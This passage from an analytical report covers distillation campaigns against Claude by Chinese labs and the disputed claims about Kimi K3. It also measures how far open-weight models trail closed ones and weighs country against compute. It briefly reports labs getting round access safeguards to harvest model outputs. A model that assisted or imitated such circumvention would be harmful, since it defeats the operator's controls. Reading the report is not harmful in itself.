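The number of exchanges is hard to interpret without knowing their length. Ho writes that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, which would be about 7,700 per exchange. At that length, Moonshot would have obtained about 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek about 1.2 billion. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, so by this rough measure MiniMax and Moonshot collected enough to make a real difference, while DeepSeek's total was small. Even 100 billion tokens would be less than 1% of the 15.5 trillion Moonshot used to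 pretrain Kimi K2, so the data would matter mainly in post-training.

None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that many commentators were unsympathetic, pointing out that authors had accused Anthropic of taking their books to train its own models. Anthropic had not announced any lawsuits against the Chinese labs at that point.

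The American government took up the accusation. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, sent agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of copying American models on an industrial scale (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). On 22 July, six days after Moonshot released K3, he wrote that the government had information that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop the model (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). CyberScoop noted that he did not explain how the government knew this. That week, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT models (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026).

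Randy Xia, who works at Moonshot, joked in reply that the company must have set a world record by training a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 quoted him in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. But 1 July was when Anthropic restored Fable after withdrawing it. The dates in Cloutier and colleagues' article imply that Fable was first released around 9 June, about five weeks before K3, and it was offline for part of that time. Moonshot could not have pretrained K3 on Fable's outputs in that time, but it could have used some of them in post-training.

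The Chinese Commerce Ministry also rejected the accusation. In a statement translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry says the claims lack evidence and amount to a double standard, because many American companies have distilled Chinese models. It names no examples. American developers do build products on Chinese open-weight models, as Hsiao (2026) observes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, but the Chinese developers chose to release those weights.

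In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported further campaigns by seven Chinese labs. It attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. Anthropic says that Alibaba used the material to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

The September account does not confirm Kratsios's claim about K3. Anthropic says Moonshot's campaign targeted Opus models, not Fable, and that Moonshot trained models on the results, but it does not say which of its models Moonshot trained this way. The only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up and switched to models with weaker safeguards.

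### How much distillation contributed to Kimi K3

In the July 2026 essay for Interconnects, Lambert wrote that if distillation contributed to K3, it did so "at most to a relatively small degree". K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index at its release. Lambert thinks Moonshot reached that rank the way the leading American labs do, by improving data, algorithms, architecture and training environments. Moonshot could not have learned a more efficient architecture by collecting Claude's answers. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers also pointed to K3's technical innovations and to the lack of evidence for the American claim.

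Lambert explained the reasoning more fully in a podcast, *Open models recap* (Lambert and Brand). Distillation helps most when a model first learns to imitate good answers. In earlier generations, a lab could get close to the frontier by doing more of this, but labs now gain most of their strongest capabilities from reinforcement learning. Lambert expects outputs from American models to save a Chinese lab a few months in a particular field. The lab would then have to find hard problems and train on them like everyone else.

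Lambert also said that the strongest model is not always the best teacher. The leading open collection of reasoning examples came from an old 32-billion-parameter model. Researchers have repeatedly tried to improve the collection with newer, stronger models, but they have not found that the strongest teacher gives the best results, and nobody knows why. If answers from a strong model were enough, other labs could catch up with K3 by training on its outputs, and they have not done so.

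Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thinks reinforcement learning makes distillation more useful. He argues that a lab can have a rival's model grade its own model's attempts, and that more accurate grades should improve training. Lambert replied that this would be too expensive and slow, since a large run can involve 20 to 40 million attempts, and that a smaller grader designed for the task might work just as well.

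Anthropic's September figures, published after this debate, weaken the objection about scale. If its counts are right, Alibaba had 151 million exchanges with Claude in three months. Many of these would have been single steps in longer tasks, so they can't be compared directly with complete attempts, but the volume is large. Anthropic also says that Zhipu and Xiaomi used Claude to judge answers, which is the practice Thompson described. It is still unclear how much of their grading they did this way or whether it helped.

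In February, Anthropic wrote that the Chinese labs' rapid advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models through distillation. In September it reported that its own experiments had found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these labs collected, but it did not say how large the gains were. Anthropic competes with these labs and so has an interest in this conclusion, but it also has records of the traffic that nobody else can see.

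The counts give some support to Lambert. Anthropic attributes over six times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to Moonshot for the same months, yet Lambert's July ranking has Moonshot third among the world's labs and Alibaba eighth. If collecting more of Claude's outputs were the main way to get ahead, Alibaba should have done better. The comparison is crude because Alibaba may have used much of the material after July, and Moonshot collected some of its material too late for K3.

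People with inside knowledge also disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, according to AsiaOne. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) judge distillation's influence "plausibly significant", but also list smuggled chips and purchased training environments among the things Chinese labs get from abroad.

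Moonshot could measure how much Claude's outputs contributed to K3 by training the same base model twice, once with Claude's outputs and once with an open model's, and comparing the results. Brand doubts that any lab will publish such a test, since doing so would reveal how it got around the closed lab's restrictions. The available evidence is consistent with Claude's outputs saving Moonshot time and compute in some fields but not accounting for most of K3's strength.

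### How far followers depend on publication

DeepSeek built a reasoning model without a paper explaining how o1 worked. A lab with enough compute, skilled staff and a good base model can often follow once another lab has shown what is possible. For such labs, the leading lab's decision to publish probably changes the delay by months.

These followers still relied on published research. R1, for example, built on the Transformer, mixture-of-experts layers and OpenAI's PPO. Cottier describes a "diffusion cascade", in which other groups publish data, software, smaller models and partial methods until they have filled in much of what the first lab kept secret. A single lab can therefore withhold its methods without delaying its rivals much, as long as others keep publishing. If every lab stopped publishing, each would have to work out the missing methods alone. The record since 2020 doesn't show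 how long that would take.

Publication matters more to groups outside the large companies, but it is not enough by itself. Cottier was 85% confident that no university, very small company or independent group had built a model like GPT-3 alone in the two years after the GPT-3 paper. Such groups had the published description but lacked the compute to train the model. Detailed methods became more useful to them once they could download base models, because post-training costs much less than pretraining.

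Distillation depends on access to a rival's model, and closed labs sell that access. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning before it answers, which makes the text less useful for training, and requires some customers to prove their identity. 祁 (2026) argues in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that American companies are trying to make followers rely more on their own compute, data and original methods. If these restrictions work, labs that depended heavily on distillation should start to fall behind, while those that caught up mainly through published research and their own inventions should lose little.

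## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

If secrecy held followers back, they should take longer and longer to match the leaders. Several groups now measure this lag, and their estimates for 2026 range from about two to ten months. Estimates for the same model can differ by a factor of four.

### How to compute a lag

Suppose a developer releases a model's weights on day D, and the model scores S on some test. Let T be the first day on which a closed model scored S or more. Then

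lag = D − T.

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Raschka compared it with earlier closed models on the Progress Index, a scale from the testing company Artificial Analysis that covers models from different years. Claude Fable 5.1 was the first of those to reach Kimi's level, on 1 September, so Kimi trailed by 64 days.

The result depends on the date chosen for D. Moonshot had offered K3.1 Pro through its own service since 23 October, as Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that day. Counted from then, the lag was 52 days. By 3 December it had grown to 93, because a lag lengthens by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. An average over all days is therefore longer than the lag at release, by about half the time between open releases. If every new open leader started 64 days behind and the next one followed 60 days later,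 the average would be

64 + 60/2 = 94 days.

All these calculations give the age of the closed models that today's best open-weight model has matched. They can't show how long open-weight developers will need to match today's best closed model.

### Months and points

A gap in points is the difference between the best closed and best open scores on the same day. It can change sharply while the lag hardly moves. Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many tests into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, it scored 151.6, which was 6.1 points below the best closed model, GPT-5.4 Pro, at 157.7. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed K2.6's score on 18 November 2025, so the lag was 153 days. On 23 April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The gap widened to 7.8 points, but the lag rose only to 156 days.

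If the frontier rises at a steady rate,

gap in points ≈ points gained per month × lag in months.

If the frontier speeds up while the lag in time stays the same, the gap in points widens. The highest score on Epoch's index was 169 on 23 October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). By 11 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). An open-weight model whose score stayed the same between those dates fell five points further behind, while its lag in time grew by less than three weeks.

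The gap in points is more useful than the time lag to someone choosing a model today, because it shows how much capability they give up by using an open one. The lag is better for studying how fast capabilities spread.

### The main estimates

In October 2025 Epoch AI compared the best open and closed models' scores since January 2023 and measured how many months later open models reached the same score. The average lag was 3.5 months, which Epoch reported as about three, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in scores at any given time was 7 points. The lag varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

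In May 2026 Epoch AI calculated the lag for each day since 1 January and got an average of four months and 8 points. This is weak evidence that open-weight models had fallen further behind, because four months is well inside the earlier interval and a daily average includes the time each open model spends getting older after its release.

A longer lag came from CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. It treated models like students sitting an exam and estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. On the resulting scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were

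3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5 times as high.

On a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

A 2026 forum analysis found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and by 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. It made about 110 comparisons across 17 tests. For each test, it set score thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and measured how long after the first closed model the first open model passed each one.

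The British government's AI Security Institute measures how well models can attack computer systems. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that these models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On 70 narrow tasks, from novice to expert level, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where an attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute considers the network result weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks.

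Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar lag for October 2026, using a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch's index. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The lag was probably shorter when GLM-5.3 came out, since Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis were already writing about it on 21 August, four months after OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

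Raschka found that several leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by about two to six months at release. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 days for Kimi K3, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo.

| Estimate | Date | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index, 2023–2025 | About 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on tests in five fields | About 8 months |
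| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index, January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| Forum analysis | 2026 | 17 tests | 4–6 months (public), 8–10 (private) |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |

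### The standing of Kimi K3.1 Pro

At its October launch, K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which compares current models. As Willison noted, only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53.

K3.1 Pro ranked second on a set of tests but much lower in everyday use. Agent Arena ranks models by signs of success or failure in real users' sessions with AI agents, such as praise, complaints, corrections and failed commands. In a ranking based on more than 17,500 sessions, K3.1 Pro was first among open-weight models but 13th overall, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. A closed lab can have several models on the list, so 13th place does not mean that twelve companies are ahead of Moonshot.

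In *Prediction*, Dborin used a chart of past lags to forecast that a developer would release an open model at the frontier on 3 December 2026. The forecast was wrong, since by Raschka's figure the best open model was three months behind the frontier on that day.

### Why the estimates disagree

DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, shows how far the choice of test can move the result:

| Test | Closed model it resembled | Lag |
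|---|---|---|
| Tests that DeepSeek chose | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| British institute's narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| British institute's simulated network | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI's tests | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

The Intelligence Index figure comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), which applies Artificial Analysis's scores to 324 open models.

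The lags are probably short in part because developers tune their models to well-known tests. They can train on problems that closely resemble the public questions, which raises scores more than general ability. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results and included two that developers could not easily train for. On a set of abstract puzzles that the ARC Prize keeps mostly private, DeepSeek's model scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. On an unpublished test of moving software from one programming language to another, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Both scored 96% on a public mathematics competition.

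Tuning may not explain the whole difference. The mathematics tests may have been too easy to separate the models, since two strong models will both score close to 100% on an easy test. DeepSeek's model also trailed, by 32% to 71%, on a hacking test that CAISI built from a university's existing challenges. It may be weaker at hard tasks with many steps, whether or not the questions are secret.

Private tests have faults too. OpenAI had some access to one of the private mathematics tests used in the forum analysis, and the ARC puzzles pass through closed labs' servers whenever someone tests those labs' models. If this exposure raised the closed models' scores, the estimated gap of 8 to 10 months is too long.

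Poor hosting can also make open-weight models look worse than they are. People with secret test questions often avoid sending them to a Chinese developer and instead run the model through another company that promises not to keep the data. Errors in that company's setup may lower the model's scores without anyone noticing. This probably doesn't explain the eight-month gap CAISI found, because CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on cloud chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked the setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores.

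Researchers also use different rules for deciding when one model has matched another. Epoch AI allows for noise by randomly redrawing its test scores many times and recalculating its index each time. It counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of these trials. If Epoch instead required a higher score, its estimate of the lag would rise from four months to six. Epoch allows for near-ties when it measures the lag in months but not when it measures the gap in points, which helps explain how a four-month lag can go with a gap of 8 points. That gap is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

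Averaging over several score thresholds can lengthen the measured lag. Suppose closed models first passed 30% on a test in July and 45% in November, and no open model passed either mark until one scored 46% the following April. Judged by the highest mark it passed, the open model is five months behind. The forum analysis's method also counts the nine-month wait at 30%, so the average lag is seven months. This average is a reasonable measure of how long gaps lasted before an open model closed them, but it differs from how far the newest open model trails the frontier.

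The British institute gave every model the same number of tokens, which favours expensive models. A full run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a user could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The lag would probably be shorter if the institute had compared models at equal spending.

### Closed models that nobody else can use

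Every estimate counts from the date a closed model became available, but labs often finish training long before then. OpenAI waited 218 days after completing GPT-4 to release it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They also calculate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days passed before it released Fable. Adding either delay to a three-month lag would more than double the lag. But open-weight developers also hold models back, so a fair comparison would need to count from the end of training on both sides, and few labs publish that date.

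Limited releases create a similar problem. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to trusted organisations working on cyber defence. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was similarly capable of building complete attacks on its own. An index restricted to generally available models would leave out Mythos Preview, date this ability from a later closed model and show a shorter lag. For this reason, Epoch AI warns that its estimate may understate the gap.

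### A gap that opens and closes

Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap widens and narrows in cycles, which an average over several years hides. A leading lab develops a new kind of model and jumps ahead. Other labs then work out what it did, reproduce the main advances and catch up, until the next jump. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and use different tests for each, because developers stop caring about a test once most models do well on it.

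The first era was defined by larger models and more data. In mid-2023, Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 on a scale where the best model of the era gets 100, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024 with a score of 86. By December, DeepSeek-V3 had nearly matched GPT-4o, the last leading model of the era, scoring 94.1 against 95.5. But OpenAI had already begun the second era, of reasoning models, with o1-preview in September. The third era, in which models work as agents, began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

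Open-weight developers took 8.5 months to match the first closed model of the reasoning era and 4.8 months to match the first of the agent era. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era, which would make it about 17 months for the first era.

The cycle fits Epoch's index, which also shows Llama 3.1 level with the best closed model shortly before OpenAI's reasoning models advanced the frontier. The halving is much less certain, because it rests on three cases and depends on when R1 caught up. On the Progress Index, R1 was 130 days behind at its release, which came 130 days after o1-preview's. By that measure, open-weight developers took 4.3 months to catch up in the reasoning era, slightly less than in the agent era.

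Leading labs have also sped up, releasing a model every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 days in the second and every 51 days in the third. Dividing the catch-up times by these intervals gives about 2.4, 2.2 and 2.9 releases per catch-up period. Followers now match a given model sooner, but the leaders release just as many new ones in the meantime.

Other studies disagree about whether the lag is growing or shrinking. In the forum analysis, it was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* estimates that it peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3, less than four weeks before R1, and fell to between 2 and 3.5 months by June 2026. The British institute found that the lag narrowed in cyber skills, while Epoch found that it widened slightly on its general index. Together, these results suggest that the lag has stayed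 within several months since 2024, with swings around new kinds of model, rather than moving steadily towards zero.

### What a stable lag says about dependence

A stable lag means that open-weight models have improved about as fast as closed ones. It also limits how long closed labs' secrets can have been decisive. If others had been unable to match a secret method for years, open-weight models would have fallen steadily further behind on tests that depend on it.

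It says much less about who relies on whom. Three quite different situations could produce the same four-month lag:

- Followers copy everything and add nothing, but always need four months to do it.
- Both groups draw on the same public research and on their own ideas, and the leaders are ahead because they have more compute.
- Leaders adopt the followers' published methods and use them in larger training runs, so that each group speeds up the other.

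In the first case, the frontier would move just as fast without open-weight labs, while in the third it would slow down if they stopped publishing. We cannot tell these cases apart from the lag alone. Lambert writes in Interconnects AI that open models are in perpetual catch-up because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. That describes the order in which capabilities appear, which could be the same whichever way ideas flow between open and closed labs.

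The lag in months also would not reveal a slowdown that affected everyone. Suppose the frontier gains 2 points a month and open-weight models are four months behind, a gap of 8 points. If a loss of shared research then slowed both groups to 1 point a month, the lag could stay at four months while the gap shrank to 4 points. Judged by the gap, open-weight models would appear to be catching up.

A pause at the frontier would better show whether open-weight labs can advance without copying closed ones. Labs that only copied would catch up after a few months and then stop, while labs with enough ideas and compute of their own would move ahead. Something close to this happened in 2024, when OpenAI was mostly making GPT-4 cheaper and faster rather than smarter. Open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 caught up with the GPT-4 generation, but a closed lab produced the next advance. This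 is only one case, and OpenAI hadn't really paused, because it had been working on reasoning all along.

The lag also doesn't separate the effect of openness from that of a lab's country. For the period from July 2024 onwards, the forum analysis gave nearly the same results when the only open-weight models it included were Chinese.

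## Whether country predicts progress once compute is counted

The best closed models are American and the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a difference in their scores could come from openness or from country. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Lambert wrote on Interconnects that "either the open-to-closed or American-to-Chinese model performance gap" had shrunk to perhaps three to five months. He didn't have to choose between the two because both gaps compare the same models. The cause matters for predictions, because a Chinese lab might close the gap by keeping its weights private if openness caused it, but not if country did.

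### Four groups of models

Separating the effect of country from that of openness requires comparing American with Chinese models of the same kind, and closed with open-weight models from the same country. The table uses Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The company changed the tests several times in 2026, and Raschka warns that scores from different versions may differ only because of those changes. Each cell therefore gives the gap between a model's score and that of a leading American closed model on the same version.

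| | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| American | Leader | Inkling 2 Mini: 37 points behind (20 against 57) |
| Chinese | Qwen3.7 Max: 14 points behind (46 against 60) | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 3 points behind (55 against 58) |

Each model is compared with a leading one: Inkling (from the American start-up Thinking Machines) with GPT-6 Astra, Qwen with Claude Fable 5, and Kimi with Claude Opus 5.5. The Qwen comparison dates from July 2026, before Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, and the other two date from October and November.

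American labs lead among closed models and Chinese labs lead among open-weight ones, so the table doesn't show a general American advantage. Chinese labs probably lead among open-weight models because the strongest American labs keep their best weights private. OpenAI's gpt-oss dates from 2025, and Google designed its Gemma models to run on phones and laptops. The top row therefore compares different labs, or one lab's best work with its smaller models. It doesn't measure how releasing weights affects a model, since a lab releases them after training has fixed the score.

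Inkling 2 Mini also makes American open-weight models look weaker than they are. Inkling 2 Small, a larger model from the same company, ranks fourth among open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's list, behind models from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai. By Raschka's count, Amazon's Ergo trailed the closed frontier by 175 days at its release, and Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed it by 64. American developers have improved their position since April, when the ten best open-weight models were all Chinese, according to Artificial Analysis's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).

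Within China, closed models have no consistent lead. In January 2026 Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored 40, behind three Chinese open-weight models, the best of which was Kimi K2.5 at 47, as Artificial Analysis' *Qwen 3 Max Thinking Benchmarks and Analysis* (2026) reports. By 7 June the order had reversed. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 61.4, Qwen3.7 Max at 56.6 and the open-weight MiniMax M3 at 54.7. The gap between the American closed leader and the Chinese open-weight model then splits into two parts:

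61.4 − 54.7 = (61.4 − 56.6) + (56.6 − 54.7) = 4.8 + 1.9.

Most of the gap would be between countries, and a little between closed and open. In July, with new tests and the newly released Kimi K3, the same sum gives

60 − 57 = (60 − 46) + (46 − 57) = 14 − 11.

The closed Chinese model now scores 11 points lower than the open one. The change of tests alone widened Opus 4.8's lead over Qwen3.7 Max from 4.8 points in early June to 10 on the later version of the tests, which The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* uses.

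The comparison rests on very few models. All the Chinese closed scores come from one company, Alibaba, which later made a 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 model open-weight, although it had usually kept its largest models closed. A single release can also change a cell's result. In September, Artificial Analysis scored the leading American models at 53, while The Code gives 44 for the best Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Six weeks later, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55. The four cells are enough to reject the idea that openness alone explains the gap, but not to estimate the size of a country effect.

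### The lag between the United States and China

The lag between countries should use the date a Chinese lab first offered a model, rather than the date it released the weights. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, this gives a lag of 52 days instead of 64.

The choice of index matters more than the twelve days. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated Kimi K3's lag on two indices the day after its launch. For each index, scaling01 took the American models that scored just below and just above K3 and counted back to their release dates. On Epoch AI's index, these were GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. K3's score, about 155.5, was much closer to the older model's, so the estimated lag is near the long end of the range.

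| Index | Range from neighbouring models | Best estimate | Lag between fitted trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 1.2–1.6 months | 1.5 months | 2.9 months |
| Epoch AI | 4.4–5.3 months | 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

Much of the difference comes from what the indices test. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index at the time, and K3 was especially good at these. In blind comparisons by the testing company Arena, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for building web pages, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old. A country's lag can therefore range from almost nothing in one field to half a year in another.

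The forecasts disagree as well. If the trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index but never on Epoch's. scaling01 also estimated when a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026. The estimate is March 2027 based on the trend for all Chinese models, and late December 2026 based on the trend for Moonshot, the fastest Chinese lab.

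### What a country effect could be

A forecaster who knew only a lab's country in 2026 would do better than chance. Three different facts could make that so, and they lead to different forecasts:

- Country can be a cause. Governments decide which chips a lab may buy, what it may release and how much public money it gets.
- Country can stand in for compute, if American labs simply have more chips.
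- Labs in one country might be better at turning compute into capability.

Controlling for compute properly tests only the last of these. It also removes part of the causal effect of country on progress, since export controls work by reducing compute. If a Chinese lab did as well as a lab elsewhere with the same compute, it would follow that nationality adds nothing to ability, but the controls could still make a difference, because without them the Chinese lab might have had more compute.

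### The size of the compute gap

Few labs disclose how much they spend on compute, but MiniMax and Z.ai had to when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares their figures with an Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI. The figures cover experiments and training but not the cost of serving users.

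| Company | Period | Research and training compute | Share for final training runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% | About $480 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $27 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $32 million |

OpenAI spent about 23 times as much as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax. On final training runs, it spent about 18 times as much as Z.ai and 15 times as much as MiniMax. This fits Epoch AI's finding that Anthropic had a more than tenfold lead over the two Chinese companies combined in 2025.

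MiniMax's language models used even less compute than the table suggests, since a video model, Hailuo 02, took about 40% of the compute for the company's final training runs. Spending is also an imperfect measure of compute. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a long training run, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations.

If copying saves followers money by letting them skip experiments, a larger share of their budget should go into the final run. MiniMax's share fits this, but Z.ai's doesn't, because it is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

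### The lag that compute alone would predict

These figures allow a rough check on whether Chinese labs do better or worse than their compute predicts. Suppose a follower uses the same methods as the leader but has less compute. It then reaches the leader's past level after

lag in years = log(compute gap) / log(yearly growth of the leader's effective compute).

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and the estimate for GPT-4.5 in early 2025 is about 4 × 10²⁷, which is growth of roughly sevenfold a year. Better methods add something between 3.5-fold, from the MIT regression, and tenfold, Ho's overall guess. Effective compute therefore grew by a factor of about 25 to 70 a year. With Z.ai's 18-fold gap in final runs, the predicted lag is between

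log 18 / log 70 ≈ 0.68 years and log 18 / log 25 ≈ 0.90 years,

or 8 to 11 months.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2 on tests of agent work, and it matched a closed model four months older on narrow cyber tasks. Z.ai thus did about as well as its budget predicts, and probably somewhat better. Distillation or tuning for public tests could explain the difference, since Chinese models look stronger on public tests than on private ones.

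The calculation is crude because it applies spending from 2024–25 to a model from 2026, and the GPT-4.5 figure could be ten times too high. A lower GPT-4.5 figure would mean slower growth and a longer predicted lag, which would make Z.ai's result look even better. I would not read much into a difference of two or three months, but the calculation shows no sign of a Chinese disadvantage beyond compute.

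### Export controls and money

Since October 2022, American export controls have restricted which AI chips companies may sell to China. Nvidia made the H800 to comply with the original rules. Denain and Wu note that it performs as many operations per second as the H100 but moves data more slowly to and from memory and between chips. Large training runs depend on all three speeds, so a lab gets less work out of each H800 than it would from an H100.

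The share of the compute gap that export controls explain is harder to estimate. At $2 per chip-hour, Z.ai's $216 million would rent about 12,000 chips for a year, and OpenAI's $5 billion would rent about 285,000. Z.ai could not have afforded anything close to OpenAI's supply that year even with unrestricted access to chips, so a shortage of money is enough to explain its gap. Alibaba is much richer, and chip supply may limit it more than money does. The two causes also interact, because investors have less reason to fund a lab that cannot buy the chips it needs.

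Lambert has heard that Chinese labs get meaningful training compute by getting around the export controls, but nobody has a reliable public measure of how much. Two signs still point to a shortage. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers after it launched K3, and Moonshot's researchers were shocked when Lambert joked that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand H100-class machines.

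Ho thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because of the controls and because Chinese chip production is hard to expand. He quotes Tang Jie of Z.ai, who said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. That was in April 2026, before K3. American companies were by then building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, so a wider gap in compute may take another year or two to appear in the models.

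### Cheap is not the same as efficient

Lambert argues that Chinese labs have an advantage because they get more capability per dollar raised. Lower salaries help, because the same payroll supports more people in China. Chinese labs have also spent far less on data than Anthropic, whose data budget Lambert puts in the billions.

None of this means they get more capability per unit of compute. scaling01 points out that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, while a remark by the head of Cursor implies about 1.5 trillion for recent Claude Opus and GPT models. If so, K3 matched some of its rivals by being larger. It also needed more reasoning tokens than American models to reach an answer.

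The regression by Mertens and colleagues measures efficiency per unit of compute directly. Converting its developer effects into multiples of compute gives the following, with small developers as the baseline:

| Developer | Country | Efficiency compared with small developers |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | United States | About 61× |
| Microsoft | United States | About 61× |
| 01.AI | China | 23× |
| xAI | United States | 13× |
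| OpenAI | United States | 10× |
| Anthropic | United States | 9× |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | China | 7× |
| Google | United States | 6× |
| Meta | United States | 5× |
| DeepSeek | China | 2.3× |

The geometric mean is about 7 for the three Chinese developers and 15 for the seven American ones. Microsoft and Nvidia account for nearly all of the American companies' apparent twofold advantage in efficiency. Without them, the American mean is about 8. The spread within each country, tenfold in China and thirteenfold in the United States, is much larger than the difference between the two countries.

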